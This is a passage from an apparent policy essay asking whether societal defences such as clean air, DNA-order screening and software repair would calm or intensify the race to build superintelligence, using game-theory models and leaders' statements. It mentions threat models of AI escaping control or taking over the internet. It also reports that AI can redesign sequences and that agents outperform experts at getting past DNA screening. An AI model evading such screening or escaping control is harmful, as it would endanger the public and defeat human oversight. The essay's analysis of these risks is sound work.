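The defence in the first row is more military than societal, but it may matter most to governments that fear a decisive strategic advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence could give its first owner such an advantage only if it undermined nuclear deterrence. Protecting a deterrent may therefore narrow the gap more than protecting hospitals would.

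Some measures that wouldn't normally count as defences also raise B. RAND's second mover benefits by adopting AI that somebody else invented, so open-weight models or a promise to sell AI to rivals on fair terms would make losing less bad. Open-weight models might also increase the shared harm by putting dangerous abilities in more hands. Both changes would weaken the incentive to rush, although greater shared harm would make everybody less safe.

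This rule is a problem for Buterin's argument. If he is right that good defences could hold off a hostile superintelligence, they would greatly reduce the shared harm, which works against the calming effect he hopes for. If Kokotajlo is right that such an AI would eventually win anyway, resilience would do little to reduce the worst shared harm. It would then be more likely to calm a race between governments, provided that it also protected them from each other.

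### The same ratio in other models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already modelled several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has some skill and chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, but the less careful the winner is, the more likely a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is "enmity". When e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

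In the simplest case, no team knows any team's skill, including its own. Each then chooses a safety level of µ/(en), where e is enmity, n is the number of teams and µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. A result of 1 or more means complete safety. With two teams and µ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 75 per cent if enmity is 1, 50 per cent if it is 0.5, and zero if it is 0.25 or less. Armstrong and colleagues find that less enmity always means less danger, and suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

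Defences that let a losing team live safely under somebody else's AI would reduce e in the same way. But Armstrong and colleagues keep the value of disaster fixed at 0, so their paper doesn't show what happens when defences make disaster less harmful. If disaster is instead worth d, a team risks losing 1 − d rather than 1, and the safety level becomes µ(1 − d)/(en). Raising d from 0 to 0.5 therefore has the same effect on safety as doubling the enmity. With enmity at 0.5, it raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 75 per cent. Here too, the outcome depends on how the gap between winning and losing compares with the harm from disaster.

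It does so again in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that disputes the common view that racing is always in a state's interest. Two states each either pause or race, and a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on expert surveys. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and loss of control is worth −C. C can be larger than 1 because human extinction could be far worse than winning is good.

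For two evenly matched states that are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, their formula makes a mutual pause stable once C is above about 1.6 if the winner takes everything. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the winner's payoff, the threshold falls to about 0.8. The drop from a safe win to catastrophe is 1 + C, and in both cases the pause becomes stable when that drop is about 2.6 times W. A defence that reduced W by 30 per cent and the drop by more than 30 per cent would therefore make a pause harder to sustain.

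Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a pause now, but that it is growing because experts, voters and governments are increasingly worried about losing control. Most of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, including open letters, polls and the new AI safety institutes. It shows concern, but not willingness to give up a lead.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma at all?

Advocates of racing believe that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other country. Katzke and Futerman assume this is true and argue that it makes racing extremely dangerous. A rival facing defeat might attack the project before it was finished. An AI able to overcome China's armed forces could also overcome America's if it escaped control. Even an obedient AI would give the few people running it enormous power over their own country.

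They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than 11 per cent sure that its rival will, so they think inspections could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough. In the worked example with second place at 5, the threshold was 92 per cent. The difference comes almost entirely from how bad they expect a race to be, so anyone who expects resilience to contain most of the damage has less reason to accept their conclusion.

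They also give an example where a government would race anyway, but resilience could help. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, and it considers being at China's mercy as bad as losing control. So it builds. Now suppose better defences make being at China's mercy only 40 per cent as bad as losing control, and China's AI would also have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. A Chinese superintelligence would then be 46 per cent as bad as certain loss of control, on average. A 20 per cent chance of that is equivalent to a 9.2 per cent chance of losing control, so holding back becomes slightly better than building.

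*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar conclusion about the race but a less encouraging one about second place. In its model, nobody builds superintelligence if both countries pause, so nobody comes second. A country whose rival pauses therefore compares building with nothing happening, and how bad it would be to lose doesn't affect its choice. It builds if the chance of doom is low enough, which means below 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good.

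In such a race, defences that make losing more bearable can't end a prisoner's dilemma, but defences against doom itself could create one. If such defences made doom only four times as bad as winning is good, the crossover would rise to 20 per cent, and a government that put the chance of doom at 15 per cent would now want to build even if its rival didn't. Making losing more bearable still reduces how sure a government must be that its rival will pause before it is willing to pause too. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and 15 per cent likely, the government needs to be about 63 per cent sure when losing is as bad as winning is good, and about 50 per cent sure when losing is only a fifth as bad.

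RAND assumes that AGI will arrive anyway and that caution only affects who gets it and how safe it is, whereas caution in the forum post's model is closer to a moratorium. Raising B can do more for countries that might agree to slow down than for countries deciding whether to stop.

### Races without a finishing line

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give a reason to doubt the proportional rule for companies. In their model, two firms can speed up or pause at any moment, and each earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. The safe level of capability rises steadily over time, and while the leading firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they settle into moving no faster than safety allows, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. At intermediate risk,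 either pattern can last.

They find that a higher risk of disaster favours pacing, so a defence that only lowers the risk favours racing. But a safe level that rises faster also favours pacing, because firms that wait for it give up less growth. They mention "institutional preparedness" as one thing the safe level could stand for. So the effect of resilience may depend on whether it makes a given overshoot less dangerous or steadily raises the level of capability a society can handle.

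Suppose, for example, that a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the risk of disaster above the safe level is constant, pacing can last only when that risk is at least 0.5. Pacing can therefore last at a risk of 0.6, but a defence that cuts the risk to 0.4 ends it. If safety advanced at 70 per cent of top speed instead, the minimum would drop to 0.3 and pacing could last at 0.4.

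A defence could halve the harm from a rival's progress, lowering the rate from 1 to 0.5. The minimum risk for pacing would then rise from 0.5 to 0.75, so firms facing a risk of 0.6 would go back to racing. Under the proportional rule, the defence should instead reduce racing, because it narrows the gap between leader and follower. But when a rival's progress does less harm, two firms that race together earn more, so they give up more by pacing. RAND's countries don't have this motive because their prize is the same size however early it arrives. The proportional rule therefore fits a contest over who gets there first better than it fits companies that profit from every improvement.

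*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) also models a technology race in which speed has a value of its own. A team that skips safety can lose its benefits in a disaster, but nobody else is harmed. If skipping safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast, teams end up working safely when the risk of disaster is above 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, skipping safety is better for everybody. Between those levels, teams skip safety although they would be better off if all of them worked safely. A defence that lowered the risk from 80 to 50 per cent would therefore create a conflict between each team's interest and the common interest. Lowering the risk further, to 30 per cent, would remove the conflict, because skipping safety would then be better for everybody.

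### Unequal defences, repeated choices and disagreement

The worked example assumes that both countries are equally well defended. Suppose instead that only country 1 has raised its payoff from coming second to 5, while country 2's is still 2. Country 2 rushes whatever country 1 does, so country 1 rushes too and gets 5.5. If country 1 shared its defences with country 2, both could be cautious and country 1 could get 7.5. A country in this position has a selfish reason to share defences, but only those that mainly narrow the gap between first and second place. Sharing defences that mainly make disasters less harmful could start a race.

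A single country's defences might be enough if the winner's prize is what it can take from the loser. When country 1 makes itself harder to exploit and raises its payoff for coming second from 2 to 5, it also lowers country 2's payoff for winning from 10 to 7. Both countries then have a gap of 5 between winning and coming second, and both can be cautious. The effect is much weaker if the winner's prize is mostly new wealth, because the loser's defences don't reduce that.

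Countries may also differ in how close they are to winning. Roussel and colleagues describe a situation they call Subversion, in which the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the country behind races because that is its best chance. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both behaved alike, and C is 2.5. By their formulas, the country behind races if the winner takes everything but pauses if the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, so defences for the weaker country matter most here.

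Real countries also choose more than once. In the undefended example, a country that breaks a truce gets 6.8 if it finishes before its rival reacts, and 4 if the rival notices in time and both rush. Keeping the truce is worth 6, so breaking it is the better choice only if the chance of finishing unnoticed is above 71 per cent. With second place worth 5 and the harm halved, the threshold drops to 59 per cent, because a race is a milder punishment when its disasters do less damage. Abraham and colleagues also find that cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round.

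Firms can retaliate against a breach only if they notice it. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that keep new models secret before releasing them. They find that at intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if the period of secrecy is short enough. Han and colleagues are more pessimistic about retaliation, because in their model, adding players who start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move doesn't make the race any safer.

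All these calculations assume that rivals agree about the payoffs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that this is unlikely, because nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. In the example where defences raise second place to 5, a country that thinks they raise it only to 4 will rush. A rival that has judged the defences correctly will also rush once it realises that the first country will.

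Better information would help rivals agree, but it could also make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger is lowest when no team knows how capable anyone is, because a leader that sees a close competitor behind it cuts corners to stay ahead. Inspectors who could confirm that a rival had kept its promise to go slowly would probably also learn how close it was to winning.

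## Which motives for racing defences can reach

The calculations so far treat the value of winning as a single number, but governments and companies want different things from winning. A defence weakens a racer's motive only if the racer fears losing something the defence protects.

### What governments say

American politicians cite both fear and gain as reasons to race. Arbel and Tokson (2026) collected several of their statements in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Vice President Vance said that if America paused for safety, Americans could find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, warned that a country that fell behind China on AI would fall behind everywhere. The White House stressed gain in its 2025 AI Action Plan, stating that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits.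 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that moving too slowly is riskier than using AI whose goals imperfectly match its makers'. In the terms used earlier, he thinks the winner–loser gap outweighs the shared harm.

Prestige is harder to separate from the other motives. The Action Plan compares AI to the space race, in which each superpower mostly wanted to show that its programme was ahead. Defences such as air filters and software patches don't make coming second less embarrassing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that when President Trump refused Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 for a slower pace, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Altman was presumably half joking, but a different prize is a more promising answer to vanity than protection is.

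There is less evidence about China's motives. Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, found that as of early 2025 the Chinese Communist Party treated AI as one priority among many and cared mostly about particular applications. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China still didn't seem intent on racing to superintelligence. However, the Chinese newspaper Global Times objected to Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out. Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips, so the suspicion has some basis. Access to chips and models might answer that complaint, but better hospitals and cleaner air wouldn't.

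### Could AI give one state a decisive advantage?

Mateusz points out that people who want America to race for a decisive strategic advantage usually hold four beliefs at once. They think that AI could in principle give a superpower this advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have it, that the country could get it soon enough to justify the cost, and that racing is its best option even if China reacts. Strong Chinese defences would weaken the belief that the United States could get the advantage soon enough, and therefore the belief that racing is its best option, but they would not affect the belief that an American advantage would be good.

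Mateusz doubts the third belief anyway. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and in his view it failed in all three. That record should discourage a government that hopes to dominate others easily, but it is less comforting to one that fears coming second, because the Vietnamese and the Afghans went through years of war to resist.

The most frightening advantage would be the power to disarm a nuclear state. Rendall and colleagues describe worries that AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such attempts and even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect espionage to keep any advantage from lasting. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems aren't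 networked, so they are hard to disrupt by hacking.

Fearon and his allies have the better case for the next few years, since an attacker would have to find nearly every submarine and launcher at about the same time. Nobody can be confident that their case would hold against a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues compare the question to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. They point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Civil defences such as well-run hospitals do almost nothing about these dangers, because they don't make submarines harder to find.

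A country could also become dominant by growing its economy faster than everyone else. In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent. If the two start at the same size, the American economy is about nine times as large after ten years. America could then pay for an overwhelming army without attacking anybody, and Chinese resilience would have done nothing to prevent this.

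Civil defences help most against cheaper methods of control, such as cyberattacks and propaganda. Vance's remark seems to be about a similar threat, dependence on AI that Beijing controls. Repaired software, backup systems that work without computers, and AI models that people run for themselves would make such control harder. But until those defences exist, the same fear is a reason to race, because an official who worries about Chinese AI will usually want more American AI.

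Checks on who is ordering DNA may stop an amateur from making a dangerous germ, but a state has its own laboratories. Clean indoor air would hinder biological attacks by either, but it would not protect against a state's missiles, drones or soldiers. Making it harder for terrorists to start an epidemic therefore gives a government that fears invasion no reason to slow its AI programme.

Plan A, which Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would deal with the fear of domination more directly. The United States and China would track down existing AI chips, move them into data centres that both sides could inspect, and raise the permitted level of AI capability together. The planners estimate that they could find 98.5 per cent of the chips, and that a cheat with the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. They expect China to accept because it is behind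 and would benefit from an enforced tie. Nobody has tried such an inspection, but if the plan worked, neither country would have to believe that it could survive the other's superintelligence.

### A race with no finish line

Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, think the prize in a military AI race is mostly imaginary. The space race had a clear goal in landing on the Moon, but military AI has no equivalent, because the two sides can keep adding capabilities and copying each other's indefinitely. The only lasting way to win would be to use a temporary lead to conquer the rival or permanently disable it, and they think politicians who want that should say so openly.

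Arbel and Tokson's main evidence is how quickly AI knowledge spreads. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and revealed little about how it worked. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers and training on them. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader that speeds up tends to make its rivals speed up too.

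They see little lasting advantage in business either, since customers can easily switch between models. If they are right, the gap between winners and losers is already small, and resilience can do little to narrow it. Governments would be racing because they overestimate the first-mover advantage, and the remedy would be to correct that mistake.

They acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips have lasted for decades, which they attribute to factories and practical know-how being harder to copy than an algorithm. Their hardest case is AI that improves itself, since a small lead could then grow quickly, though they expect diminishing returns, as with most technologies, and shortages of hardware and electricity.

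Arbel and Tokson made this argument in May 2026. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Faster progress doesn't necessarily mean longer leads. That same month, Alberto thought other companies would find it hard to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, but by mid-October Forlini (2026) had reported in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that Meta had done so. Meta's catching up supports Arbel and Tokson's argument, but it is weak evidence about a period in which AIs do most of the research.

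If leads are short because secrets leak, stronger protection against the theft and copying of models would make the race worse. A lead would last longer, so coming first would be more valuable. Such protection could also keep dangerous models away from criminals. Amodei wants it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

### What companies want

Companies have a commercial reason to race that has nothing to do with China. Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to an unnamed source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic had made a profit for two quarters in a row, was preparing to go public, and put its total potential market at $30 trillion. Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion in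 one funding round to expand its infrastructure and AI development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

Better protection for banks and hospitals doesn't change which company gets this money, but it might increase the total, because customers who trust their defences can use AI for more things.

In July 2026, 1,171 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, but didn't specify how much of that pressure is fear and how much is the hope of gain. One signatory, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, wrote that by default companies and countries have an interest in pushing "the accelerator all the way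 down", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*. Another signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panic, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

Altman said developers might have to go slower to allow "enough time for society to harden around these new capability levels" (quoted in Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). On this reasoning, the slowdown gives society time to build defences. Once they were in place, the reason for going slowly would be gone, and Altman's company could speed up again.

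Amodei's September essay also cites fear, but mostly of AI itself. He was worried by AI that builds AI and by the July attack on Hugging Face, and he thought a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He wants outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination between companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He thinks this would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Unlike defences, coordination can therefore ease the commercial motive, because a company that slows down along with its rivals doesn't fall behind them.

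Amodei also believes that a careful developer should be in front, a motive few companies openly share. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he argues that a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices. He asks job candidates who choose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in that practice. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to win a race on safety, and that others copy it in both. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the method still works from second place, though less powerfully, and Mowshowitz treats this as a reason not to insist on being first.

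If resilience let society contain a careless company's AI, it would matter less whether a careful company stayed ahead. Amodei would still want the influence over recruits, customers and regulators that comes with leading. He also says well-built AI will be among the best tools for defending against badly built AI, so the need for defences could become another reason for Anthropic to stay ahead.

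Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk supported Amodei but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that users would avoid AI that disobeyed them, that companies are liable for the harm they cause, and that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months without asking anyone else to wait. He also urged labs to spend most of their computing power on products rather than on AI that improves itself, according to *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026).

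According to Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg had written a month earlier that any policy delaying American models, even by a month, could seriously damage American leadership. This is consistent with Meta's own much longer delay if Meta wasn't leading at the time, because its delay would then have done little harm to American leadership. But in that case he was defending Meta's freedom to catch up as well as America's lead. *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* (Barmann, 2026) interprets his refusal the same way.

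### How much of the pressure resilience could relieve

| Motive | Who has voiced it | What might weaken it | Likely effect of resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear that a rival state will dominate | Vance, Amodei | Secure nuclear forces, inspections | Small, except against cyber and biological attack |
| Fear of subversion or cyberattack | Vance | Repaired software, backup systems, AI that people run themselves | Large, if the defences work |
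| Revenue and market position | Anthropic, to its investors | A slowdown that binds every company | None, or a slight increase |
| National prestige | Trump, the AI Action Plan | Another source of prestige | None |
| Belief that a safer developer should lead | Amodei | Defences that can contain a careless developer's AI | Moderate |

Nobody has measured how much each motive contributes to racing, so any estimate of how much defences could reduce it overall is a guess. A reasonable guess is that resilience could relieve a substantial part of what governments say they fear, but provide very little of what companies want.

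Resilience might affect companies indirectly. Arbel and Tokson quote a technology lobbyist who argued against state regulation because "We're in a race with China", and they suspect that the race gives some laboratories a convenient excuse for neglecting safety. If better defences made Washington less afraid of China, that argument would be less persuasive, and Congress could more easily restrain companies whose own motives defences cannot change. This only works if the fear is sincere, because a politician who uses China as an excuse to leave companies alone will find another excuse.

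Public statements are poor evidence on that point, because most of them serve the speaker's interests. Amodei proposed a slower pace when his company was winning, as Karpf observes, and Zuckerberg opposed one while Meta was catching up. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang also sees little need for a slowdown, and his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that everyone in the race uses. None of them is necessarily lying. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine, and OpenAI lost training time to its pauses that summer. But a market leader would say much the same whether it sincerely feared AI or just wanted to keep its lead.

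Racers' behaviour when a fear recedes is better evidence. Alberto judged in September that China was too far behind to threaten Western dominance of AI. American companies were still investing heavily in more capable systems at the time. If he was right about China, most of the pressure on those companies came from one another, and stronger national defences wouldn't have relieved it.

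## Whether biological, cyber and informational defences can arrive in time

Defences can reassure a frightened government only if they arrive before the capability they are meant to stop. Until they arrive, the prospect of good defences can increase the danger. A country that expects to be exposed for two years and safe afterwards has the most reason to race during those two years, and a rival considering an attack would want to strike before they ended.

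The length of the exposed period varies between domains. Fitting air filters across a country takes years. A programmer can fix a software flaw in an afternoon, but a hospital may take months to install the fix. It isn't clear that anybody has a defence against persuasion.

### How much less a disease could spread

Buterin expects cleaner air to cut transmission fourfold. He guesses that tests that tell people within hours that they are infected would cut it another threefold, as long as those people then stay away from others, and that even a crude boost to the immune defences of the nose and lungs would cut it by a further factor of 1.5. Multiplying these gives 18, so he expects a total cut of perhaps 10- to 20-fold, enough to stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, including measles. He offers these as rough numbers and cites no trials for them.

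Without defences or immunity, a flu patient infects roughly 1.5 other people, a patient with the Covid strain of early 2020 about 3, and a measles patient about 15. The table divides these figures by Buterin's cuts and by some weaker, invented ones. An outbreak dies out if the result is below 1.

| Defences in place | Cut in spread | Flu | Early Covid | Measles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, as Buterin guesses | 18-fold | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
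| All three, at the bottom of his range | 10-fold | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| Clean air alone, as he guesses | 4-fold | 0.38 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| All three, but weaker (2 × 1.5 × 1.2) | 3.6-fold | 0.42 | 0.83 | 4.17 |
| Clean air alone, half as good | 2-fold | 0.75 | 1.50 | 7.50 |

His claim about measles holds for an 18-fold cut but not for a 10-fold one. Much weaker defences would still have stopped early Covid, though only narrowly. Defences that fell short of his numbers would therefore save many people from natural diseases. They would be less reassuring against a weapon, because its designer could aim for a germ that spreads too easily for them to stop.

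His factors are hard to achieve because they apply to a whole population. Cleaning the air in a room prevents only the infections that would have happened there. A fourfold cut means preventing three quarters of all infections. Equipment that stopped 90 per cent of the spread in a room would therefore have to be in the rooms where 83 per cent of infections happen, including many homes. A threefold cut from testing means preventing two thirds of infections. If 70 per cent of people used the tests, they would have to prevent nearly all the infections they would otherwise cause.

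Ultraviolet lamps seem to work in a room, but installing them in only some of the rooms people use may achieve very little. In 1941 the engineer William Wells found that measles spread much less in Philadelphia-area classrooms he had fitted with the lamps than in ordinary ones. Later trials in other schools found little benefit, probably because the pupils were also infecting each other on buses and at home.

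Multiplying the three factors also assumes that each works as well alongside the others. That is doubtful, because people who learn they are infected go home, where they are least likely to have good filters. No trial has shown anything close to an 18-fold cut across a whole population.

Early detection could make up for some of this. Ordinary PCR tests look for known genetic sequences, so they miss new germs. Buterin wants equipment that can detect unfamiliar sequences in the environment. If infections double every three days, noticing an outbreak at a thousand cases instead of a million gains about a month. A month is long enough to isolate people and hand out masks, but short for making a vaccine. The technology is young. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* lists a Wired article about a start-up, Radical Numerics, which says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens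 without an internet connection.

### What AI has added to the biological threat

Whether biological defences that take years to build will arrive in time depends on how quickly AI enables people to make biological weapons who couldn't before. Successful attacks have been very rare, partly because people with the skill to carry them out seldom have the motive. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports Amodei's fear that AI will give that skill to people who already have the motive, but also that experts still disagree about how worried to be.

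The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study run in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. Half the participants, chosen at random, had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

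Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, though that gap could be due to chance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

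So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of finishing. It is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 didn't give amateurs the skills of virologists in eight weeks, but it doesn't rule out a modest boost, which would matter if enough people tried. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

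How long this reassurance lasts depends on why the volunteers failed. If they lacked hands-on skill, better chatbots might not help them much. But an analysis of their chats by the non-profit SecureBio and RAND, listed by Homeland Security Newswire, found that the models often gave incorrect advice, which better models can fix. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which seems unlikely to last.

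AI models already do well on written biology tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, leading virologists averaged 22 per cent and novices using AI scored 28 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own, so the novices got only about half of what the models could offer.

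Robots might remove the human bottleneck altogether. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 per cent. The laboratory was well equipped and had OpenAI's cooperation, advantages that a state would have but a terrorist wouldn't.

Bengio and colleagues note that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of newer models, so governments are planning for a threat that was last measured more than a year earlier.

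### Checking orders for DNA

Turning a digital design into a germ requires physical genetic material, which most laboratories order from companies that make DNA to specification. These companies can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and refuse to fill it. This screening has moved faster than any other biological defence, and it costs much less than refitting a country's buildings.

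Until recently, American suppliers of synthetic DNA screened orders voluntarily. Gammack, whose company sells such DNA, calls this "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* and points out that a supplier who skips the checks may win the order. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, along with leaders of companies that make DNA.

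On 5 November the White House issued a policy that covers only researchers with federal life sciences funding. They will have to buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more genetic letters, using software verified by NIST, the government's standards institute. The machines must block jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says that the policy came 15 months after its deadline and won't be in full force until October 2027.

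The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, who include most of the amateurs in the feared scenario. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article relaying the journal Science, reports other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that a terrorist could assemble a dangerous sequence from pieces too short to be screened. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy leaves out DNA printers already in use, and that there are ways to alter a germ without ordering its DNA. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and no assurance of funding.

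American rules also can't stop a customer from ordering abroad. China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which proposes that the two governments discuss screening because neither would have to give up much. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) points to similar screening efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep American customers, in which case much of the world could end up screening without a treaty.

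Sentinel Bio, a funder, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If suppliers met both targets, and the 90 per cent referred to those that screen, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would face a 72 per cent chance of refusal. An attacker who tried two suppliers would have a 48 per cent chance of getting the order from at least one of them, but also a 92 per cent chance that at least one would flag it.

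That deterrent disappears if the attacker knows which suppliers don't screen. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't tell which suppliers might let an order through. This makes sense against terrorists, but it makes a race harder to calm. ChinaTalk calls screening "relatively verifiable", but a rival government would learn no more from public records than a terrorist would. To check each other's screening, American and Chinese officials would have to swap test results privately or agree to place secret test orders with each other's suppliers.

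AI is also weakening the screening method itself. Comparing an order with known pathogens works when a threat resembles something in the database, but Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks different and still does harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have already beaten the median human expert at tasks that involve getting past screening. Screeners will have to keep improving to remain as effective as they are now, so a certificate issued in 2027 may offer little assurance in 2029.

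Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The balance between attack and defence is therefore probably shifting slowly towards defence against amateurs, from a low base. It has hardly moved against a state that makes its own DNA, because the defences that would help, such as clean air, early detection and fast vaccines, are years from wide use.

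One advantage of clean-air defences for calming a race is that anyone can inspect them. A foreign diplomat can look at the filters in an office block, and engineers in either country can test the same model. Identifying who caused an outbreak is much less certain. A Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense piece, also in Homeland Security Newswire's list, warns that AI could design agents that today's methods can't trace to their source. A government that couldn't tell a rival's attack from a laboratory accident would have more to fear from both.

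### Flaws found quickly and fixed slowly

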